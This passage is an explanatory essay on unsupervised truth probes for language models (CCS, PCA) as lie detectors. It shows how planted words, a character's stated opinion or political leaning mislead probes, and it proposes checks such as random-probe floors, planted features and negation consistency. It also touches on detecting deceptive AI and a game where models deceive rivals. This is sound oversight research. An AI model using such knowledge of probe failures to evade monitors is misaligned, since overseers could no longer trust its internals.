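In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued, according to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, that the consistency of knowledge cannot by itself guarantee that a method identifies truth. For example, in the Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true and its negation is false, so a probe that tracked what is true in the stories would obey the rule for negation perfectly. So would a probe that tracked the opinions of someone consistent but mistaken. Levinstein and Herrmann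 also found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. The reviewer of Burns's essay thinks their results may mean that normalisation doesn't always remove the difference between the answer words.

### When an opinion varies more than truth

The example with four questions shows how a probe can go wrong even when the hidden states represent truth perfectly. The first coordinate records the answer word and the second records truth. Suppose each prompt also gives the opinion of someone called Alice, and the hidden states have a third coordinate that is +3 if the text's answer agrees with hers and −3 if it doesn't. Alice answers yes, yes, no and no, so she is right about questions 1 and 4 and wrong about 2 and 3.

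| Question | Correct answer | Alice's answer | φ(x⁺) | φ(x⁻) | φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | (5, 1, 3) | (−5, −1, −3) | (0, 2, 6) |
| 2 | No | Yes | (5, −1, 3) | (−5, 1, −3) | (0, −2, 6) |
| 3 | Yes | No | (5, 1, −3) | (−5, −1, 3) | (0, 2, −6) |
| 4 | No | No | (5, −1, −3) | (−5, 1, 3) | (0, −2, −6) |

The averages are (5, 0, 0) and (−5, 0, 0), so normalisation removes only the answer word. The average squared difference is 4 along the truth coordinate and 36 along Alice's. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so no direction that combines them exceeds 36, and PCA returns (0, 0, 1) or its reverse. It puts questions 1 and 2 in one group and questions 3 and 4 in the other. The probe is right about questions 1 and 4 if the first group means "Yes", and about questions 2 and 3 if it means "No", so its accuracy is 50% either way. A labelled probe could use the second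 coordinate and get every question right.

Other methods don't help here. DRC's score is 2 for the truth direction and 18 for Alice's. RRC and the two-peaked search cannot distinguish the two directions, because both give perfectly opposed projections and perfectly tight groups. With b = 0 and θ held at length 1, the CCS loss is about 0.072 along the truth direction and 0.002 along Alice's.

If Alice's coordinate had a size of 0.9 instead of 3, PCA would find the truth coordinate, because PCA picks whichever coordinate varies more and uses no labels or logical rules. A distraction that correlates with truth would be much harder to notice. If Alice were right 75% of the time, the probe would still track her coordinate, but its 75% accuracy would make it look like a respectable truth probe.

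### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this, using Chinchilla, T5, and a version of T5 that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained CCS, PCA and k-means probes on film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss. In each experiment they compared an ordinary prompt with an altered one.

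The simplest alteration was to add a meaningless word. A random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" after the answer, and the other half with "Shed". With Chinchilla on film reviews, all three methods did well on the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the altered ones. PCA and k-means had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

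On DBpedia, however, truth remained the direction of greatest variance in Chinchilla, and the added word came second. PCA and k-means kept giving correct answers, while CCS sometimes found truth and sometimes the word. The instruction-tuned T5 was also more resistant to the added word, though some of its CCS probes still learned it. With the original T5, every unlabelled method was at chance on DBpedia. Logistic regression could solve the task, so the hidden states contained the answers, but truth was presumably not prominent enough for the unlabelled methods to find.

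A random word at the end of the text is an unusually strong distraction because the experimenters read the hidden state at that word. In a decoder-only model like Chinchilla, they could avoid the problem by reading the hidden state at the answer token, before the added word.

That solution doesn't work for an opinion that comes before the answer. In the next experiment, the researchers introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert on film reviews whom everybody agrees with and copies. After the review, they stated whether Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random, and then asked for the model's own view. The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the tone of the review poorly. This time CCS was consistent across random starts. The problem appeared in every Chinchilla layer the researchers tried, so choosing another layer would not have solved it. One mention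 of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead probes on Chinchilla and T5, but it took several to mislead probes on the instruction-tuned model.

These probes may not have tracked what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer. Also, in a prompt where everyone copies Alice, "I think it is positive" is a likely thing to say after she has called the review positive, whatever the review is like. A probe can therefore follow likelihood instead of truth without representing Alice's beliefs. Either way, the probe gives the wrong answer about the review.

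In a third experiment, the prompt contained no opinion about the text being classified. Instead, three solved examples showed how Alice sorted short texts from DBpedia by topic. In the altered prompt, she gave wrong answers about companies, with the explanation that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". Half the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of the direction meant "true", so a probe that had learned Alice's habit would be visibly wrong about companies.

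Almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers, although plots of the hidden states showed that the altered prompt also separated companies from other topics more sharply. Probes on the instruction-tuned T5 were accurate with both prompts, but those on the original T5 seemed mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company, even with the ordinary prompt.

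This experiment bears most directly on the worry that a probe will report someone else's view, but its result is also the least secure. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried to replicate it on three other models, but CCS remained accurate on all of them. They did replicate the effect of random words. Alice's stated opinion also distracted probes in several of their models, though less than in the original experiment. With Mistral 7B it lowered the average accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few of the probes had learned her opinion, so a distraction can make a probe inaccurate even when the probe doesn't learn the distraction itself.

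### Why an added word survives subtraction

The Banana experiment is puzzling at first because both texts of a pair end with the same word. Subtracting one hidden state from the other should cancel that word, just as it cancels the topic of the question. The same is true of Alice's opinion, which is also in both texts. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability, which violates the rule for negation.

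The word survives only if the model also represents a combination of the word and the answer. Suppose the hidden states have one coordinate for the answer, one for the word, and a third that is +1 for two of the four combinations and −1 for the other two:

| End of the text | Answer | Word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
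| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Subtracting the "negative" text's coordinates from the "positive" text's gives a difference of 2 along the answer coordinate for every pair, which normalisation removes. The difference along the word coordinate is always 0. Along the coordinate that combines the two, the difference is 2 for the Banana pairs and −2 for the Shed pairs, and an unlabelled method searches for this kind of split.

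In logic, such a combination is called an exclusive or (XOR), because it depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. No weighted sum of the answer and word coordinates can reproduce it, so the model has to represent it along a separate direction. Truth has the same structure in a contrast pair. A text is true if it says "Yes" and the correct answer is yes, or if it says "No" and the correct answer is no. Whether the text agrees with Alice has this structure too. Truth and agreement with Alice are both useful for a model to compute, but it is hard to see why it would compute whether "positive" occurs with "Banana".

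Marks (2024) investigated this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features will generally also linearly represent their XOR. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments with Llama 2 13B to disprove it. But he found that linear probes could read such XORs, including some with no apparent use.

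One explanation in the discussion of his post is interference. If the same parts of the network help record both the answer and the word, the model will record the answer slightly differently after "Banana" than after "Shed". A probe can read the combination from that difference if it is systematic. Another possibility is that the model computes many combinations early in case a later layer needs them. Both explanations suggest that useless combinations should usually be fainter than the features they come from.

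The evidence on whether models represent arbitrary combinations of features is mixed. Another researcher, using a different model, put one of two names before product reviews and tried to read the XOR of the name and the review's tone. Probes for each feature alone reached over 90% accuracy, but the probe for the combination reached at most 75%. A linear probe could reach 75% even if the model did not represent the combination, because it can compute the rule "one or both conditions hold" from the two separate features, and that rule agrees with XOR in three cases out of four.

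Weak combinations of features still matter more to a method without labels than to most others, because subtraction has already removed the strong features that both texts share. If the truth signal is weak, a minor side effect of the computation may be larger than that signal.

### Small changes of wording

People would not normally add "Banana" to a prompt, but they do have to choose its wording. Farquhar and colleagues tested three natural wordings on TruthfulQA. The first was a plain prompt that gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. TruthfulQA's creators had written this text to improve the model's answers, not to confuse a probe.

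With Chinchilla, the plain prompt reduced accuracy most for PCA and k-means. The instructions helped even without the named professor. The differences were less systematic in the other two models, and many of the original T5's results were no better than chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that these instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. This may be too strict, because the instructions might make the model evaluate statements that it would otherwise only read. Laurito and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they included a labelled probe when they tested the same three styles of prompt on another dataset of misconceptions, CommonClaim. The average accuracies in per cent for Mistral 7B, with ordinary normalisation, were:

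| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA on differences | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The labelled probe did equally well with every wording, so the information was just as available with the plain prompt. The instructions seem to have made truth account for more of the difference between the texts, which helps only a method that has to find the direction without labels.

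Text after the answer can also make CCS less accurate. Roger added short endings to prompts for GPT-J. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or a request to mark the answer made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, while a probe trained with labels did as well as before. CCS lost less accuracy eight layers earlier. Roger suggests that the last layer mostly contains what the model needs to predict the next word, so the truth of an earlier statement may no longer be prominent there.

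### Why CCS and PCA agree

If CCS relied on the logical structure of knowledge, we would expect its answers to differ from those of PCA, which was not designed around that structure. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods' answers question by question. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of questions, which is 68% if both are 80% accurate. In every case they tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods would.

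This agreement supports Emmons's argument that the contrast pairs matter more than the loss. It is fairly weak evidence on its own, because two methods that both detected truth would also tend to fail on the same difficult questions, and so agree more often than methods with independent errors. It is stronger evidence when combined with the planted-feature results, where the two methods often made the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues also take it as a warning about future methods, since methods designed for very different reasons may find the same prominent feature.

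### Many accurate directions

An accurate probe may be only one of many. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, Roger trained a CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, then trained another with a direction required to be at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA, average accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% between the first and second probes and remained high throughout. The decline was larger with GPT-J, but still small.

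Roger concludes that CCS finds one of at least 20 directions that could each be the model's belief. Sums of these directions often work well too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, so choosing one would take at least 20 bits of information.

A commenter under his post, evidently Burns, questions whether 20 directions are 20 different features. Suppose a model copies the truth value of a text into 20 coordinates, all +1 for a true text and all −1 for a false one. A probe that reads any one of these coordinates is accurate and at right angles to the other 19, but all 20 probes give the same answers. More generally, if true and false texts form two well-separated groups in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries can separate them.

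Another of Roger's results is consistent with this. He used labels to find the direction from the average false text to the average true one and removed it from the hidden states. Both CCS and a labelled probe then fell to about 50% accuracy, so that one direction had contained everything a linear probe could use. Other commenters noted that this may reflect geometry more than anything specific to language models, because simple artificial data can behave the same way. Still, it shows that many accurate directions are compatible with a single underlying feature.

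As the reply suggests, we can decide by comparing the probes' answers. If one probe is right 92% of the time and another 91%, they can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, so they must behave similarly on these datasets. They might still disagree on questions that no person can answer, which are the ones where agreement would matter.

### Can anyone list the truth-like features?

In his essay, Burns anticipated the objection that other features might look like truth and proposed a way to deal with them. He expects a model to track only a few such features consistently. It may often be useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks about him. One could find a feature with CCS, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on until there are no more. If one of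 these features is the model's own belief, identifying it should take only about one to three bits of information. Burns thinks even 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would probably not change the situation much.

He also suggests how to make the choice without labels. On questions that a very capable model can answer but people can't, a feature for what people would say should be close to 50–50, while a feature for what the model believes should strongly favor one answer. Some models might also represent what a deceptive AI would say. He suggests that this representation should contain more information about when the AI is lying, which one could use to tell it from the honest one.

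The test based on confidence needs scores that fall when there is no known answer. Existing methods don't provide them reliably. Canavan and colleagues found that the methods gave nearly as confident scores for political opinions as for mathematics. People can also be confident and wrong, so a feature that represents what people would say might not show uncertainty on a subject full of popular misconceptions.

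Farquhar and colleagues dispute the assumption that only a few features in a model would behave like truth. Representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe helps a model predict internet text. Adding more logical rules to the loss would not exclude these features, because a simulated character's beliefs can obey the same rules. The researchers expect better rules to eliminate meaningless distractions such as the word "Banana", but not the beliefs of simulated characters.

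These experiments don't settle how many such features a model represents by default, because the Alice prompts all bring her up, and Burns explicitly made an exception for prompts that ask about a particular person. How much that exception matters depends on how often real texts include somebody's view. They often do, since news reports, reviews and online discussions are full of stated opinions.

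In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported a poll of five of the authors. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful in making AI systems safe, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider class of unlabelled methods that rely on consistency. In a 2024 talk on the group's behalf, Varma suggested looking beyond consistency for differences in how models represent truth and other features, which would mean studying the network's internal workings in more detail than a linear probe does.

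### Prominent features in less artificial data

Canavan and colleagues' 2026 stress test included features more like those in real data, and it covered prompting, easy-to-hard probes, CCS and PCA. One task showed Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem and asked whether the first was more correct. In the altered version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

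The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had the largest effect because the model represents agreement with him more prominently than punctuation or tense. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not measure prominence separately.

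Two further tasks used features already in the data. The LIAR dataset consists of claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and the researchers used uncorrelated labels for each claim's accuracy and political leaning. Every method correctly followed political leaning when the question was whether a claim was left-wing. But when the question was whether the claim was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

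A set of comments from news sites produced a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting separated toxic comments from harmless ones at least as well as it separated explicit comments from the rest.

Changing the question in the prompt was therefore not enough to make most methods answer it. This is more troubling than the Banana experiment, because nobody had added anything to the political claims or the comments. Part of the reason may be that a model with 8 billion parameters lacks the specific facts needed to check a politician's claim, while the wording often reveals the speaker's politics. But the same problem would arise in real use, and the probe would still separate its inputs into two neat groups.

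### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training. For each question, they averaged the two hidden states of the contrast pair. The average keeps what both texts share, such as the word "Banana", while truth should cancel because one text is true and the other false. They then used a standard algorithm to cluster questions with similar averages, and normalised and rescaled the hidden states of each cluster separately.

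The table of added words shows why this can work. In a cluster that contains only Banana prompts, the combination coordinate is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, just like the answer word, so subtracting each group's average removes it. Truth still varies from question to question within the cluster, so it remains.

These are the average accuracies in per cent for Mistral 7B on film reviews:

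| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 |

A labelled probe reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the method recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues used ordinary normalisation on the test questions, so the probe had to ignore the distraction there. Clustering made almost no difference in their experiment on prompt wording, which had no planted feature to remove.

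Canavan and colleagues also applied it to a harder distraction, mathematics problems with a professor's opinion, and neither CCS nor PCA improved appreciably. A likely reason is that the opinion didn't divide the prompts into clusters. Alice's opinion was always one of two fixed sentences, but the professor named a different number for each problem. Whether he agreed with the first solution depended on whether that number matched it, and this may have had little effect on the average of the two hidden states.

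Normalising a small cluster can remove most of the truth signal if every question in it has the same correct answer. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five questions. If "Yes" and "No" are equally common, a random cluster of five has a 1 in 16 chance of this happening. The risk is greater when topic and truth are related, because questions on the same topic tend to fall into the same cluster.

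### Ensembles and easy labels

An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that at least some of them have found truth. Canavan and colleagues reversed the probes that disagreed with the rest, but this isn't enough to recover truth in the four-question example. The scores for Alice's direction are 6, 6, −6 and −6, and those for truth are 2, −2, 2 and −2. Their sum is 8, 4, −4 and −8, so the ensemble still gives Alice's answers. Rescaling the probes to give each the same influence lowered accuracy on the problems with a professor's opinion.

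Easy questions with known answers can help decide how much weight to give each probe in an ensemble. Canavan and colleagues measured each probe's AUROC on statements that one number is larger than another, and increased the weights steeply with the score. Their formula gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. But in an ensemble of 128 probes, 127 useless probes at 0.5 would together still have more than twice the weight of one probe at 0.9.

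They also trained single probes on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard questions and the ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped that the CCS loss, which needs no labels, would find features relevant to the hard task, and that the supervised loss would exclude features unrelated to truth.

This protection has a gap because the statements about numbers don't mention a professor, so nothing in their hidden states varies with his opinion. The supervised loss is then the same however much weight the probe gives to agreeing with him, while the CCS loss can still fall if that weight is large. The same problem comes up for labelled probes in general in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, since a probe can't learn to ignore a feature that never changes in its training data. The easy questions would need to contain the same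 distraction as the hard ones, with labels that show it is irrelevant.

In practice, neither ensembles nor mixed training worked reliably. The clearest success was that of the PCA ensembles on the political claims.

When people know the distraction, they can often remove it from the text. They can delete Alice's opinion, or write each question once with each opinion and average the hidden states, which would cancel her coordinate in the four-question example. But someone has to notice the opinion first, and some features cannot be edited out. A politician's leaning, for instance, is part of the claim that the probe is supposed to check.

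## Checking a probe when the answers are unknown

A probe trained without labels is most useful on questions that nobody can answer, but then nobody can see when it fails. A probe that has learned somebody's opinion rather than the correct answer still sorts the questions into two groups, often with a low loss and confident scores. Canavan and colleagues warn of such unnoticed failures at the end of their 2026 stress test, using the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody has a test set of such cases, so a poor method could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically. They add that even a method that did well on all their datasets could run into an unforeseen problem on a real task.

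No procedure removes this risk, but the six checks below catch many bad probes. Some of the checks need a rehearsal task, which is a set of questions with known answers that resembles the real set in subject, wording and length.

| Check | Known answers needed | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random-probe floor | On the rehearsal task | The pairs and the choice of sign explain all the accuracy | The probe tracks something that merely correlates with truth |
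| 2. Labelled ceiling | On the rehearsal task | The hidden states hold nothing a linear probe can use | The unlabelled method misses it, or the real questions differ |
| 3. Agreement across starts, prompts and layers | None | The answers depend on an accident of training or wording | All the probes make the same mistake |
| 4. Planted feature | None | This feature, at this strength, misleads the method | A feature nobody thought of planting misleads it |
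| 5. Held-out logical relations | None | The answers often contradict one another | The answers are consistent and false |
| 6. Expert-checked sample | On some real questions | Accuracy is low on questions experts can answer | Accuracy is low on the rest |

### The floor and the ceiling

To find the floor, one draws a random direction θ of length 1 and, without training it, scores it exactly like the trained probe. Scoring a hundred such directions gives a good idea of the range. Roger did this with UnifiedQA and GPT-J in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, and the random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. These floors are probably higher than usual because he used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

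Random probes would average 50% if we didn't choose the sign that scores higher for each one, so the trained probe and the random baseline need the same scoring rule. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, and reports that random directions had an AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. It scores each direction without choosing a sign, so the average should be 0.5 whatever the hidden states contain. The narrow spread over ten random seeds is more informative, because it suggests that few of the directions separated the prompts with either sign.

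A commenter under Roger's post, evidently Burns, agrees that random probes are the right comparison but doubts that they do so well on most models and datasets. He also points out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors by 80%. By the same measure, a trained probe that scores 80% when random probes score 75% cuts errors by only 20%, which is a small gain from training.

The ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained with labels on the rehearsal task, using the same model, layer and prompt format. If it is close to 50%, there is no point in continuing. A high ceiling does not guarantee that CCS will come close to it. In the 2022 experiment, the ceiling averaged 84% and CCS averaged 71%.

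A ceiling can also be misleadingly high if the labelled probe has fitted details of one prompt format. Jang and colleagues trained labelled probes on prompts answered "Yes" or "No" and applied them to prompts in which "B" meant correct. With a strong penalty on large weights, AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. With a common software package's default penalty, it fell from 0.79 to 0.62. The ceiling is therefore worth measuring on a second format.

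### Agreement between probes

The next check uses the real questions. The first step is to train probes from at least ten random starts, with several wordings and at several layers. The second is to reverse the answers of any probe that disagrees with the first probe on more than half the questions. The last is to count how often each pair of probes disagrees.

The share of questions on which two probes disagree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, without any labels. If they disagree on 30% of yes-no questions, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. There is no lower limit, because two probes that agree on everything could both be wrong about everything. In Farquhar's experiments, for example, probes from different random starts mostly agreed on the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompt, rather than on the correct answer.

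Researchers often compare probes' directions as well as their answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses cosine similarity and a probe's AUROC on a task it was not trained on. Roger found that ten random starts gave roughly the same direction on datasets where CCS was accurate, and he considers even a similarity of 0.4 large. In 1,024 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. But the answers matter more than the directions, because probes with quite different directions can give the same answers.

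Wordings that change the meaning of "Yes" are an especially hard test. Jang and colleagues trained a labelled probe on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and applied it unchanged when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 at the last layer but hardly changed halfway through the model (0.786 against 0.783), so a failure at one layer does not mean the information is gone.

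They also repaired the probe by removing from it the few directions along which hidden states for the same input differed most when the instructions changed. This needed no further labels and restored AUROC to 0.802. Removing the same number of random directions did not help.

When a probe's accuracy changes with the wording of the prompt, it can be hard to tell whether the hidden states have changed or only the newly trained probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* separates the two using a game in which a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally but reversed to a rival. Probes were trained on labelled ally prompts and tested on recovering the true bit from rival prompts. Across 14 wordings of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained afresh for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on another wording and left unchanged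 stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The paper therefore recommends reporting results for both retrained and unchanged probes.

### Planted features and held-out logic

The fourth check is to add an irrelevant feature to randomly chosen texts and see whether the probe learns it. This needs no labels because the tester knows which texts have the feature. The tester first runs the existing probe on the altered texts to see whether its answers change, then trains a new probe on them. If the new probe predicts the added feature better than it reproduces the original answers, the method is not safe to use on data that contain anything similar.

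Farquhar and colleagues offer their altered prompts as sanity checks of this kind. A realistic distraction is a better test than a random word. In a collection of customer complaints, it could be a confident remark by the customer about who is at fault. Failing the check is strong evidence against the method, but passing it shows only that the planted feature did not mislead the probe.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) provides a general method for the fifth check. The method pairs a relation P between inputs, which people can verify, with a relation Q that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. For example, P could be that one statement is the negation of another, and Q that exactly one of them is true. People can check both without knowing which statement is true. The paper applies the method to chess positions and forecasts, among other cases, and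 finds that models violate such constraints.

The check must use a logical relation that training has not already enforced. CCS trains a probe to give opposite probabilities to "Yes" and "No" after the same statement, so doing this successfully is little evidence that its answers are right. A fairer test is whether the probe gives opposite answers to "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals", each with its own contrast pair. Suppose a probe answers 200 such pairs of statements and calls both statements true, or both false, in 30 of them. Each of those 30 pairs contains exactly one error, so at most 370 of the 400 answers, or 92.5%, are right. Each of the other 170 pairs may contain two right answers or two wrong ones.

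*Probing the Geometry of Truth* trains probes on affirmative statements, tests them on the negations of those statements, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. That threshold is too low for someone who intends to rely on the answers. A probe should do nearly as well on the negations as on the original statements.

The model's own answers are a poor reference for checking a probe. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any instruction training. The models' answers separated them much less well, as measured by d′, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in standard deviations. The d′ was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, so Apertus tended to rate the false statements as truer. Disagreement between a probe and the model on negated statements is therefore weak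 evidence against the probe.

### Polarity-aware probing

In November 2025, Sadiekh and colleagues turned the negation check into two measures. For each pair of opposing statements, a CCS probe gives probabilities s⁺ and s⁻ to the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ to the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should amount to rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ to h⁺. CCS training does not enforce this. The measures are

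polar consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻),

contradiction index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻.

Despite its name, polar consistency is best when it is close to zero. A negative value means that the probe prefers one statement when the text ends in "Yes" and the other when it ends in "No". The contradiction index is roughly the probability of accepting both statements or rejecting both, so it should be low. The first three rows below are Sadiekh and colleagues' own illustrations, and the last two follow from the formulas:

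| Probe's behaviour | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Gives every text 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives every text 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

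The first two rows have almost the same values, so the measures cannot show which statement is true. A probe that rejects every text gets a perfect score on both measures. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore insist on reading them together with accuracy, but accuracy requires labels.

The first of three datasets has 622 pairs of statements. Some pairs are negations, and others are looser opposites, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The second has 625 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. The third is a copy of the second with "ttt" in place of "not".

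For models with at least 2 billion parameters, the measures differed little between the first two datasets, on average by 0.030 for polar consistency and 0.073 for the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322, respectively. Instruction-tuned models had better and steadier values than base models. But even among the layers of the larger models where accuracy was at least 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.410. This is closer to 0.50, the value for a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5, than to 0.17, the value in the ideal case.

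These results show that the probes respond to the meaning of "not", but they don't show that the probes track truth. A probe for whether a statement is kind, or whether most people would approve of it, would also reverse its answer when "not" is added. Many of the statements are value judgments anyway, such as "Men should not show vulnerability". The measures are more useful for rejecting probes than for confirming them. On factual statements and their negations, a high contradiction index is a sign of failure that doesn't require labels.

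### What 100 expert answers can establish

Suppose a probe answers 1,000 questions. Experts answer 100 of them, drawn at random, without seeing the probe's answers, and the probe is right on 85. With p = 0.85, n = 100 and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = (0.869 ± 0.073) / 1.038,

or roughly 77% to 91%. If the experts could have answered any of the 1,000 questions, somewhere between 90 and 230 of the probe's answers are probably wrong. With 400 expert answers and the same accuracy, the interval would narrow to about 81–88%.

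Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. If "Yes" is correct for 80 of the 100 questions, the probe might get all 80 right but only 5 of the 20 where the answer is "No". Its accuracy would be 85%, but it would be nearly useless for finding the "No" cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends splitting results by the correct answer for a similar reason. Two of its models seemed to deceive rivals about half the time, but splitting the results showed that each gave rivals the same answer every time.

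The experts' answers are also a poor test of a probe if they were used to choose it. The best of ten independent, useless probes would get about 58 of 100 questions right by luck. It is safer to use 20 of the answers to choose the sign, and the layer if necessary, and the other 80 to measure accuracy.

If the experts can answer only 600 of the 1,000 questions, and the 100 checked questions come from those, the interval describes only the 600. Overall accuracy is 85% if accuracy on the other 400 is also 85%, 71% if it is 50%, and 51% if it is zero. Checking all 600 would not narrow this range.

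Random sampling cannot help because the questions experts can answer are not a random subset of all questions. They are the ones on which human knowledge is good, and on those a probe for truth and a probe for what experts would say give the same answers. The two probes can differ only on the other questions. In the game with allies and rivals, for one wording of the instructions, two probes were both perfect on ally prompts, where the true bit and the expected reply are the same, so no number of ally prompts would have distinguished them. On rival prompts, where the true bit and the expected reply are opposites, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

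A more useful check is to test the probe on questions for which the competing explanations predict different answers, such as questions that specialists can answer but most people get wrong, or forecasts whose outcomes become known after the model's training. Experts could also spend several days on a handful of the 400 questions. These checks are expensive, and they provide little evidence about questions that no amount of work would settle.

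### What to report

Someone who publishes or relies on the answers of an unlabelled probe should state:

- the model and version, the layer, the token and the exact prompts
- where the questions came from, which ones were removed, and what is known about the share of "Yes" answers
- the training method, the number of random starts, and the results of all of them, including the ones that failed
- the random-probe floor, the labelled ceiling and the calibrated zero-shot accuracy, all on the same questions and with the same scoring rule
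- the outcome of each check, with the planted features and logical relations described in enough detail to repeat
- how many questions the experts checked, how they were chosen, how many the experts could not answer, and the accuracy for "Yes" and "No" separately, with intervals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* lacks intervals for some of its main results because calculating them requires the exact number of test cases of each type, which its author did not keep.

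A separate list should cover every use of labels. Labels can be used to choose the sign, layer, wording and cut-off, to balance the data, and to decide which results to keep. Roger, for example, used only datasets with a labelled accuracy of at least 90%, and Sadiekh and colleagues restricted their comparison with "ttt" to models that had reached 62.5% accuracy. Both choices are reasonable for research, but someone without labels could not make them, and the results describe cases already known to be favourable.

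Jang and colleagues set a good example by stating that they used labels to determine the original probe and measure the results, but that the directions they removed came from unlabelled texts. They also settled the method and wrote down their predictions before adding one of the models. Anyone using a probe on questions whose answers are unknown can likewise decide, before looking at the probe's answers, which check results would make them discard it.
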